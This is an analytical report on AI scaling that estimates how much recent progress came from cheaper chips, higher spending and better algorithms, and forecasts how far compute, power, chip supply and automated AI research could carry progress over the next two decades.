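A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, in a fixed number of steps. A hard problem may need more. If the model writes out intermediate results, it can use them to compute later tokens, much as a person uses scratch paper. This takes more compute, since writing 10,000 tokens needs about 100 times as many operations as writing 100. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to use the extra tokens well.

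A developer can also have the model try a problem many times, much as a chess program can examine more moves. Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured the effects of both repeated attempts and reinforcement learning in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested it on other tasks, including a set of puzzles called BoxNet.

| Qwen3-14B on BoxNet | Correct on one try | Correct on at least one of 1,024 tries |
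|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 34.0% |
| After | 9.9% | 51.0% |

More tries helped, but even with 1,024 tries at each puzzle, the original model never solved about two-thirds of them. If it had a 3.8% chance on every puzzle, it would almost certainly have solved them all. Its successes were instead concentrated on some of the puzzles, and repetition did little for the rest. Training on mathematics enabled the model to solve some of those remaining puzzles.

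In the last column, a puzzle also counts as solved if any answer is right, even if the model can't identify which one. A program can often check each answer to find the correct one when the task is to write computer code or a formal proof, but someone may have to read all 1,024 answers when the task is to write a business plan.

On mathematics tests, Cheng and colleagues more often found that the trained model did better with a single try but solved fewer problems than the original when each had 1,024 tries. Training seems to have made the model rely on approaches that usually work and drop others that occasionally solved a hard problem. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, so training probably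 did more than reinforce approaches the model already used.

### What the curves leave out

A scaling law predicts average error but not which skills a model will have. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Google's Gemma the same mathematics training. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Similarly, Braun found that chess networks that predicted stored positions more accurately did not always play better.

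It is also hard to predict when a skill will appear, partly because many tasks have several steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 61% of the time. Steady progress on the individual steps can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new skill. To forecast that arrival, researchers would need to know how many steps the task has and how reliable the model must be at each one, and they can't work out either from the loss.

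The formula also assumes a steady supply of new text, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models that never ran out of fresh data. With the 2024 constants, a developer who has only 14 trillion tokens cannot bring the loss below 1.850, however large the model. Because text should grow as fast as the model, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. Gray's estimate of a petabyte for everything ever printed comes to about 250 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of about 2 × 10^28 operations would use all of it. The internet adds much more, but much of that text is repetitive or poorly written.

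Reinforcement learning can get around this shortage where a program can judge the results. Braun's chess network could learn from 3.25 million games, none of them played by humans, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Mathematics and programming offer similar checks. In fields where only people can judge an answer, the time they have for judging may limit training before computing power does.

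## How much of AI's progress has come from better hardware?

Cheaper chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2020, and about an eighth of recent AI progress when better methods are included. The rest of that progress came from higher spending, new algorithms and better training data. These shares are rough, and the sources of progress are hard to separate because researchers need computing power to find new methods and often to benefit from them.

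### Chips and spending

A company can increase training compute by spending more or by getting more computing for each dollar. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave these growth rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 2.3 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | 1.8 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49 times | 0.6 |

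Spending and price-performance multiply, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the measured growth of 5. To divide the credit between two factors that multiply, one can count doublings, which amounts to comparing logarithms:

ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5 = 0.40 ÷ 1.61 = 0.25

Counting factors of ten gives the same answer. The training compute of the top models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is four factors of ten. If chips improved 1.49-fold a year, they would account for one of those factors, and higher spending would account for the other three.

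The figure for training compute starts in 2020, however, while the one for chips starts in 2023. This mismatch probably matters little, because dividing 5 by 3.5 gives an implied chip improvement of 1.43 times a year, which would make chips' share 22%. The choice of models matters more. Our World in Data reports that the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. That is 47 times GPT-4's total from three and a half years earlier, so compute grew only threefold a year, and chips would account for 36% of that growth. But about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so the database may be missing larger runs.

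The figure of 1.49 is based on how much compute the average dollar spent on AI chips bought each quarter, in constant 2025 dollars. It depends on which chips companies ordered as well as on what engineers had invented. Compute per dollar hardly rose until mid-2024, so nearly all the growth in compute from 2023 until then came from higher spending.

The figure may also understate how much hardware has helped companies run models. By November 2026, each unit of 8-bit arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as much work by AI agents as it had a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6), because of better memory and links between chips.

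Spending has grown just as fast at individual companies. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its annual rate of spending rose about 90-fold, while the amount of computing a dollar buys rose about 3.5-fold.

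### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. If a new method halves the compute required, a training run of 10^25 operations performs as well as a run of 2 × 10^25 operations under the old method. Researchers call that larger figure effective compute.

Nobody can observe the quality of an algorithm directly, so researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth that remains after they account for labor and capital. Any error in estimating the effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

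The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* did this for image recognition. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet, a 2012 network, with 44 times less compute, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. The paper warned that this may greatly understate progress, because the measurement starts only once a capability exists and so leaves out the work that made it possible.

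The best-known early estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a formula to hundreds of models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving every eight months. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. By these figures, algorithms supplied a little under 40% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

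The formula assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, who co-wrote it, calls this assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He also acknowledges an argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around a different problem. Most AI tests last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single test covers a long period. The team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, using the formula

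score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models had scores on several of the same tests, the team could place all the models on one scale, even those with no test in common.

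They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the team used three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

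e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = about 6

The weak point is k, which is based on only twelve models. Using only Llama 2 gives a fourfold annual gain, while using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, and the full range is from 1 (no progress at all) to 50. The less compute adds to capability, the more of the improvement the formula attributes to better methods. In February 2026, Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That guess includes the training done after a model has learned from text, which most published estimates largely miss.

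### The share left for chips

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold. The share that comes from cheaper chips is then

ln 1.49 ÷ ln 30 = 0.40 ÷ 3.40 = 0.12

The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress. Rounding makes one row add up to 101%.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Cheaper chips | More spending | Better algorithms and data |
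|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 2.8 times (2024 estimate) | 15% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 times (2025 central estimate) | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| 50 times | 7% | 22% | 71% |

The uncertainty about algorithms is enormous, but it mostly affects the balance between algorithms and spending. Chips supply a quarter at most. (The 10.7-fold growth in effective compute that Alexander used to reassess Cotra's forecast is lower than thirtyfold because it assumes threefold algorithmic progress and slower growth in training compute.)

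If chips had not improved since 2020 but companies had spent just as much, today's training runs would use about a tenth of the compute. Effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, so that tenfold gap would take eight months to close, or 17 months if algorithms had contributed nothing. The real delay would probably have been longer, since researchers would also have had less computing power for experiments, and investors might have been less willing to pay.

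The price of using AI is a separate check, because customers can see it. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Chips that improve 1.49-fold a year explain about 16% of that fall. Other causes include smaller models that do the same work, more efficient software and perhaps thinner profit margins.

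Hardware looks far more important over a longer period. The Pentium Pro processors in the fastest supercomputer of 1997 could each perform at most 200 million operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would have taken more than three billion of them five years. No budget could have covered that, so decades of better chips were necessary for modern AI, even though they explain little of its recent acceleration.

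### Better models from less training compute

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the company did this by starting from a smaller model and putting more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Leading models normally took about a year to improve that much.

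*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) gives the losses of Anthropic's models, going back to 2023, from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study discussed in the previous section, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his view that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 had already passed that figure in early 2025.

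Post-training explains part of this. The same article gives figures for four of OpenAI's models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, which had a very large training run, predicted text best and scored ten points more than GPT-4o. The reasoning models o1 and o3 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4o but scored 15 and 22 points more, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach them to work through problems. Across three successive Claude Sonnet models, pretraining loss likewise stayed at 0.279 while the capability index rose from 130 to 140.5.

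Reinforcement learning takes compute too, and reasoning models write much longer answers. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the switch to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but also made them considerably more expensive to run. Some of the gain credited to algorithms therefore depends on hardware that the training figures don't include.

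*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figure of 10^26 operations includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the word "most" in Anthropic's disclosure leaves room for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. This matters for comparing companies because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, at 166 and 164. Anthropic has not said whether Fable 5.1 took fewer than 10^26 operations. If it did, Anthropic needed at most about a ninth of the compute that OpenAI is thought to have used for Astra.

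IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. Companies have reason to say that, and outsiders can't check it. McCandlish used the disclosure about training compute to argue for lowering the threshold at which AI laws apply from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. He is therefore less likely to have understated the figures to avoid regulation.

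The limit of 10^26 also covers only the training run that produces a model. Such a run would cost about $50 million at the hardware cost of Colossus 2, about 20 cents per exaflop-second, with chips working at 40% of their peak speed. Anthropic spends nearly 200 times as much on computing every quarter, mostly to serve customers, run experiments and produce training data. So Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

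### Evidence that compute matters more

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Kaplan's. It compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Its statistical model separates four influences on those scores: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model.

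Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Methods shared across the field reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, but the compute used for the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied.

That last figure overstates the growth at the frontier. The comparison starts with Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, and ends with GPT-4.5. GPT-4 came out in the same months as the study's earliest models, but it was more capable than Llama 2 and used over 20 times as much compute. Training compute grew perhaps 10- to 20-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, not much more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. The data also end just as reinforcement learning was becoming a large part of training.

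The findings about smaller models don't have this problem. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Within single companies, after adjusting for release date, models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of their compute as those near the bottom. Developers have mostly needed bigger training runs to build the best possible model, but they can rely on better methods to match last year's best. This helps explain why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much, since some track the best models and others track the least compute needed to reach a fixed level.

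### ARC-AGI-3 as a test

Some AI progress has been too fast to come from better chips, and one example shows this without a statistical model. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small interactive puzzle games without instructions. People could solve all of the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

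Over those eight months, at Epoch AI's rate, the performance that a dollar buys would have risen by

1.49^(8 ÷ 12) = 1.30, or 30%

Training compute would have roughly tripled on its fivefold trend. In the data that Mertens and colleagues studied, ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by 2.2. If compute had the same effect on ARC-AGI-3, 30% more would have raised a score of 1% to 1.1%, and tripling it would have raised the score to 1.4%.

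The two tests are very different, so those numbers are only illustrative, but the gap is too wide for cheaper chips to explain. New training methods explain it much better. OpenAI could also have paid for much more computing, both in training and while the model played. The score probably overstates general progress, because designers of new tests choose tasks that current models fail, and developers can train on similar tasks once a test is public. The same GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100%, 30 points higher, when it was connected to the games through a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, with no new chips or further training.

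### Algorithms that need large computers

All of these calculations treat compute and algorithms as separate sources of progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that they are closely connected. The team wanted to know which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain of 2012–2023. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9, because their effects partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for inventions the team didn't test, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

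Most of the missing gain appeared only in larger training runs. Before 2017, language models were usually LSTMs, networks that read a text one token after another. Transformers, which replaced them, process all the tokens of a passage at once. To reach a fairly high error, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a lower error, which takes a bigger run, it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the typical large runs of 2023, the trend gives these gains:

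| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else the team counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total, measured in doublings. For a researcher who never went beyond 10^16 operations, the methods of 2023 might be only 20 times as efficient as those of 2012, a smaller gain than the improvement in hardware over the same years.

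The total of 3,360 works out at about 2.1 times a year, which would raise the chips' share of effective compute growth to 17%. But the total depends on extending a trend from LSTM experiments that used fewer than 10^17 operations to runs more than 100,000 times larger. A 25% error in the measured difference between the two trends would change the total considerably. The study also ran no experiments on training data and stopped before reinforcement learning became important.

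Data may matter more than any change to the model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of public model designs and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025, at up to 10^19 operations. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The runs were small, so they would miss most of the gains that depend on scale. Still, much of what researchers call algorithmic progress seems to consist of choosing, cleaning and writing better training text. Companies increasingly use existing AI models to do that work, which also takes computing power.

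There are two ways to interpret the link between scale and algorithms. One is that good algorithms naturally need large computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is whichever is smaller. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. The paper's other interpretation is that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because their companies were building ever larger computers. If training compute had stayed the same, they might have looked for methods that work better at a fixed size, and the history would then say little about how far algorithms could go without more hardware.

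Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers. The models are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size, so the apparent yearly progress comes entirely from making them larger. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies compare each new method with one only a few months old, in which case this effect would barely distort their figures. If so, Kaplan's judgment about Anthropic's models may be more reliable than estimates that reach back to 2012. The companies haven't published the measurements that would settle this.

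Researchers also need large computers to discover these methods, because an idea that helps only in big runs can look mediocre or even harmful in a small experiment. Some algorithmic progress is therefore due to the hardware used for testing, and nobody has measured how much. If algorithmic progress were entirely independent of compute, cheaper chips would account for 12% of the growth in effective compute, using the sixfold estimate. If it came entirely from having more compute, all the growth would trace back to compute, and cheaper chips would account for a quarter of it, the same share as for training compute. The true share is probably between the two.

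## How far could hardware growth carry AI in the next two decades?

By 2046, better chips alone could let a fixed budget buy about 2,900 times as much computing as it buys today. At its recent pace, the training compute of leading models grows by that much in five years, mostly because companies keep spending more. They can't keep raising spending at that rate for another decade. Once spending growth slows, the pace of AI progress will depend largely on whether better methods can make up for slower growth in computing, and researchers disagree about whether they can.

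### If budgets stopped growing

The previous section gave two growth rates from Epoch AI: chip performance per dollar rises 1.49 times a year, and the training compute of frontier language models rises 5 times a year. Compounded, they give

1.49^20 = about 2,900

5^5 = 3,125

If budgets stayed flat, hardware would therefore take two decades to deliver what recent growth delivers in five years.

The next table starts from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, which used an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations.

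| Training run (operations) | Compared with GPT-6 Astra | Date at 5 times a year | Date with a flat budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 11 times | 2028 | 2032 |
| 8 × 10^28 | 85 times | 2029 | 2037 |
| 2 × 10^29 | 213 times | 2030 | 2040 |
| 2.7 × 10^30 | 2,900 times | 2031 | 2046 |

The flat-budget dates are probably too early because they assume that a rate measured over three years will last for twenty. Chips may reach their energy limit around 2043. That limit allows efficiency to improve about 440-fold, while the computing power that a fixed sum buys would grow 2,900-fold by 2046. The chips bought for that sum in 2046 would therefore need nearly seven times as much electricity as the chips it buys now, which would add to the cost.

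The calculation also leaves out better algorithms, which have recently contributed more than chips have. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, AI would advance quickly even on a flat budget. But researchers need computing power to find and test new algorithms, so a freeze on spending might slow that improvement too.

### How long can spending keep growing?

GPT-6 Astra's training run would have cost about $470 million at the hardware cost of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center. Training costs have been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. If that continued, one run would cost about $250 billion in 2031 and $130 trillion in 2036, which is roughly what the world produces in a year. Growth at this rate has to end within ten years, probably well before then.

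Company revenue sets a nearer limit. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. A $250 billion training run would take two and a half years of that revenue, even if the companies spent nothing on anything else. Their revenue is growing very quickly, so a run of that size in 2031 isn't absurd, but investors would have to believe the growth will continue. Some plans have already proved too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

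Companies could also move chips from other work to training. According to Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training*, training, experiments and serving users each account for roughly a third of AI's power demand. A company that used all its chips for training could triple its training compute, but only once. That equals about eight months of growth at a fivefold annual rate, and the company would have to stop serving users and running experiments during the training.

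### A forecast for 2030, checked in 2026

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, asked how large a training run would be technically possible by the end of the decade. It set aside whether companies would want to pay for one. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, which would lead to runs of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. The study estimated how large a run each possible bottleneck would allow:

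| Possible limit | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would become a constraint first, followed by chips.

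The last row gives a limit that money can't easily remove. Training changes a model's parameters in steps, and each step must finish before the next begins. Adding chips lets a developer process more text per step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the model little. If data centers across the United States worked on one run, linked by an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber, each step would require signals to make two trips around the loop, which takes about 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would therefore have time for about 240 million steps. At 60 million tokens per step, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 operations, so delays are no obstacle to the runs planned for this decade. On a flat budget, training wouldn't approach the lower end of this limit until about 2046.

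So far, growth in training compute is close to the forecast. The study's reference point was Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024 and trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 8 × 10^26 by September 2026, slightly less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Measured from GPT-4 in March 2023, growth falls short of the forecast, because a fourfold annual rate would have reached 2.6 × 10^27, nearly three times Astra's estimated total. Training compute must now grow about 3.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. At the threefold annual rate seen since GPT-4, it would reach that level in mid-2031.

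#### Power

The reference model's 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected a run 5,000 times larger to need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts, because chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and runs would last three times as long. Chip efficiency has since improved by about 40% a year, instead of the 28% the study assumed. If that continues, the same run would need about 3 gigawatts.

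The computing equipment at Colossus 2 already had a capacity of 946 megawatts in August 2026, close to the bottom of the study's range for 2030. But by the study's estimate, the run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, 13 times as many as Colossus 2 has. Epoch AI expects the next very large site, Meta's Hyperion, to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless another site overtakes it, the capacity of the largest data center will by then be doubling about every 11 months, compared with every seven months recently. A developer could still combine several sites.

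Connecting new power plants to the grid is a bigger obstacle than paying for them. According to the 2024 study, financing all the gas power plants they needed would raise AI companies' hardware costs by only about 20%. The increase would reach 40% by 2030, since newer chips use more electricity per dollar. A gas or solar plant can be ready in under two years, but new plants in the United States have waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and a new transmission line takes about ten years.

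The International Energy Agency's latest projection, from November 2026, supports this concern: under governments' stated policies, data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). That is an average of 114 gigawatts, about twice today's level. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the projection involves $4 trillion of spending, and that the agency counted 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Morales describes power grids, rather than chips, as the real bottleneck.

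A doubling by 2030 doesn't leave room for recent trends in AI to continue for long. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. If chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, the electricity needed to run each new batch grows by

2.5 ÷ 1.4 = 1.8 times a year

After four years, the new chips made in a year would need about ten times as much power as this year's. AI uses only part of data centers' power, so its use can grow faster than the total for a while, but it can't grow tenfold if the total only doubles.

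There may also be political limits. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency expects a large rise in emissions over the same period. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had pledged to become carbon neutral by 2030, but according to the 2024 study, such pledges were unlikely to hold if enough money was at stake.

#### Chips and memory

In the 2024 study's projections, one company gets at most about a fifth of the world's AI chips, so a 20-million-chip training run would require a world total of about 100 million H100-equivalents. Supply has grown very fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 2024 study cited forecasts of 1.5 to 2 million H100s for all of 2024.

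Still, training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. If it grows fivefold a year while new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest training run must double its share of the world's chips every year or run for longer. Eventually that share can't rise any further, and training compute can grow only as fast as supply. Even at 2.5 times a year, a 2,900-fold increase would take less than nine years. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could slow the growth of supply further, since AI chips already use most of the memory of this kind that factories produce.

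#### Data

The study estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, some 30 times as much as the largest known training set of the time. Text and model size should grow together, so using 30 times as much text would mean training a model 30 times as large, which takes 900 times as much compute, or about 8 × 10^28 operations. Starting from GPT-6 Astra, training compute would reach that level in 2029 at fivefold growth, or in 2037 on a flat budget.

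The limit on training data is the least certain. The supply of usable text could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, depending on how much of the web is worth training on and whether companies can get private data. Pictures, sound and video might triple the supply. Reinforcement learning, which needs less human writing, has also become much more important since 2024.

A year later, Epoch AI's follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again found that growth in computing, investment, data and energy could continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gave for a slowdown were nervous investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. It also identified AI taking over much of AI research as a possible cause of a sharp break from the trend.

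### Would AI slow down with computing?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries to calculate how much a compute slowdown would affect AI capability. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric developed by the evaluation group METR. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

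Their model has two parts. Time horizons grow with effective compute, so larger training runs and better algorithms both lengthen them. Algorithms improve when a company runs experiments, but ideas get harder to find, so a fixed amount of computing power for experiments produces slower and slower progress. Algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if the computing power for experiments keeps growing. In growth rates, this becomes

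growth of time horizon = g × (growth of training compute + h × growth of experimental compute)

Here g measures how much effective compute lengthens the time horizon, and h measures how much experiments improve algorithms. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth of time horizons. Slower compute growth reduces progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

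To estimate g, the team compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, much as Ho and colleagues had done with Llama models. They estimated g at 0.454, which means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer (10^0.454). A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation. Because Meta had trained Llama models of every size on the same text, the team also adjusted for the balance between model size and training text, which raised the figure to 95%. The gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

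The team then used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information, which imply that growth in its computing will slow from about 2028. This delays longer tasks considerably:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

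Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress toward them happens before the slowdown. If the leveling off in the largest models is real, the one-week milestone is also delayed by seven years.

With flat budgets, growth of 1.49 times a year gives a quarter as many doublings as growth of 5 times, so by the same method time horizons would double every 28 months instead of every seven. They would still grow about 360-fold in twenty years. Todd forecast that the time horizon at 80% reliability would be about six hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October. Growing 360-fold from there, it would reach about 2,200 hours by 2046, slightly more than a working year. If the method holds for that long, then even with flat budgets, AI could usually finish a software project that would take a person a year.

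Its weakest part is the link between experiments and algorithms. Computing power and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so there has been no slow period to show whether they would slow down together. The Llama and Qwen comparison doesn't help, since it measures the effect of training compute while algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues say they assumed that progress in algorithms depends only on experimental compute, which rules out the possibility that many more researchers could speed it up.

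### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

If AI could do AI research, a company might get the equivalent of a hundred thousand extra researchers without buying new chips. These AI researchers would find better algorithms, which could let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, so progress might speed up by itself. People who expect this call it a software-only singularity or a software intelligence explosion.

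*AI 2027*, the best-known fast-takeoff scenario, describes AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence within a year. Chip performance per dollar improves by only half in a year, so nearly all of that gain would have to come from software. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to 75% in July. At 65%, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expect training compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which would delay the takeoff further unless automated research makes up the difference.

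The opposing argument is that researchers need computers to test their ideas, especially ideas that help only in large training runs, and AI systems doing research would need them just as much. Choosing experiments more carefully helps, but it can't entirely replace running them. The AI systems would also need chips to run on, so a company with a fixed supply would have to divide it between the systems and their experiments.

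Economists describe this as a question of substitution, or how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI that research labor has a weight of 0.67 in producing better algorithms and computing power has the remaining 0.33. Whitfill and colleagues use these weights in an appendix, with a formula in which extra labor always helps:

research input = researchers^0.67 × computing power^0.33

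Both quantities are measured relative to today. If computing power stays at 1 and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold, research input rises about a hundredfold. But suppose that researchers and computing power are poor substitutes. One formula for this, with the same weights, is

research input = 1 ÷ (0.67 ÷ researchers + 0.33 ÷ computing power)

However many researchers there are, the first term can only shrink to zero, so research input can never rise more than threefold.

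| With computing power fixed | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only computing power matters | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Poor substitutes | 2.5 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| Extra labor always helps | 4.7 times | about 100 times | No limit |

The delays in the previous table assume the top row. The disagreement about a software-only singularity is largely about which row is right. Past data can barely distinguish them because AI companies have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, and no laboratory has yet had a thousand times as many researchers with the same number of chips.

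Even the bottom row doesn't guarantee that progress would keep accelerating. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Which effect wins depends on the weight of labor multiplied by h, the gain in algorithms from extra research input. Ho and Whitfill put h at about 0.95, so the product is

0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64

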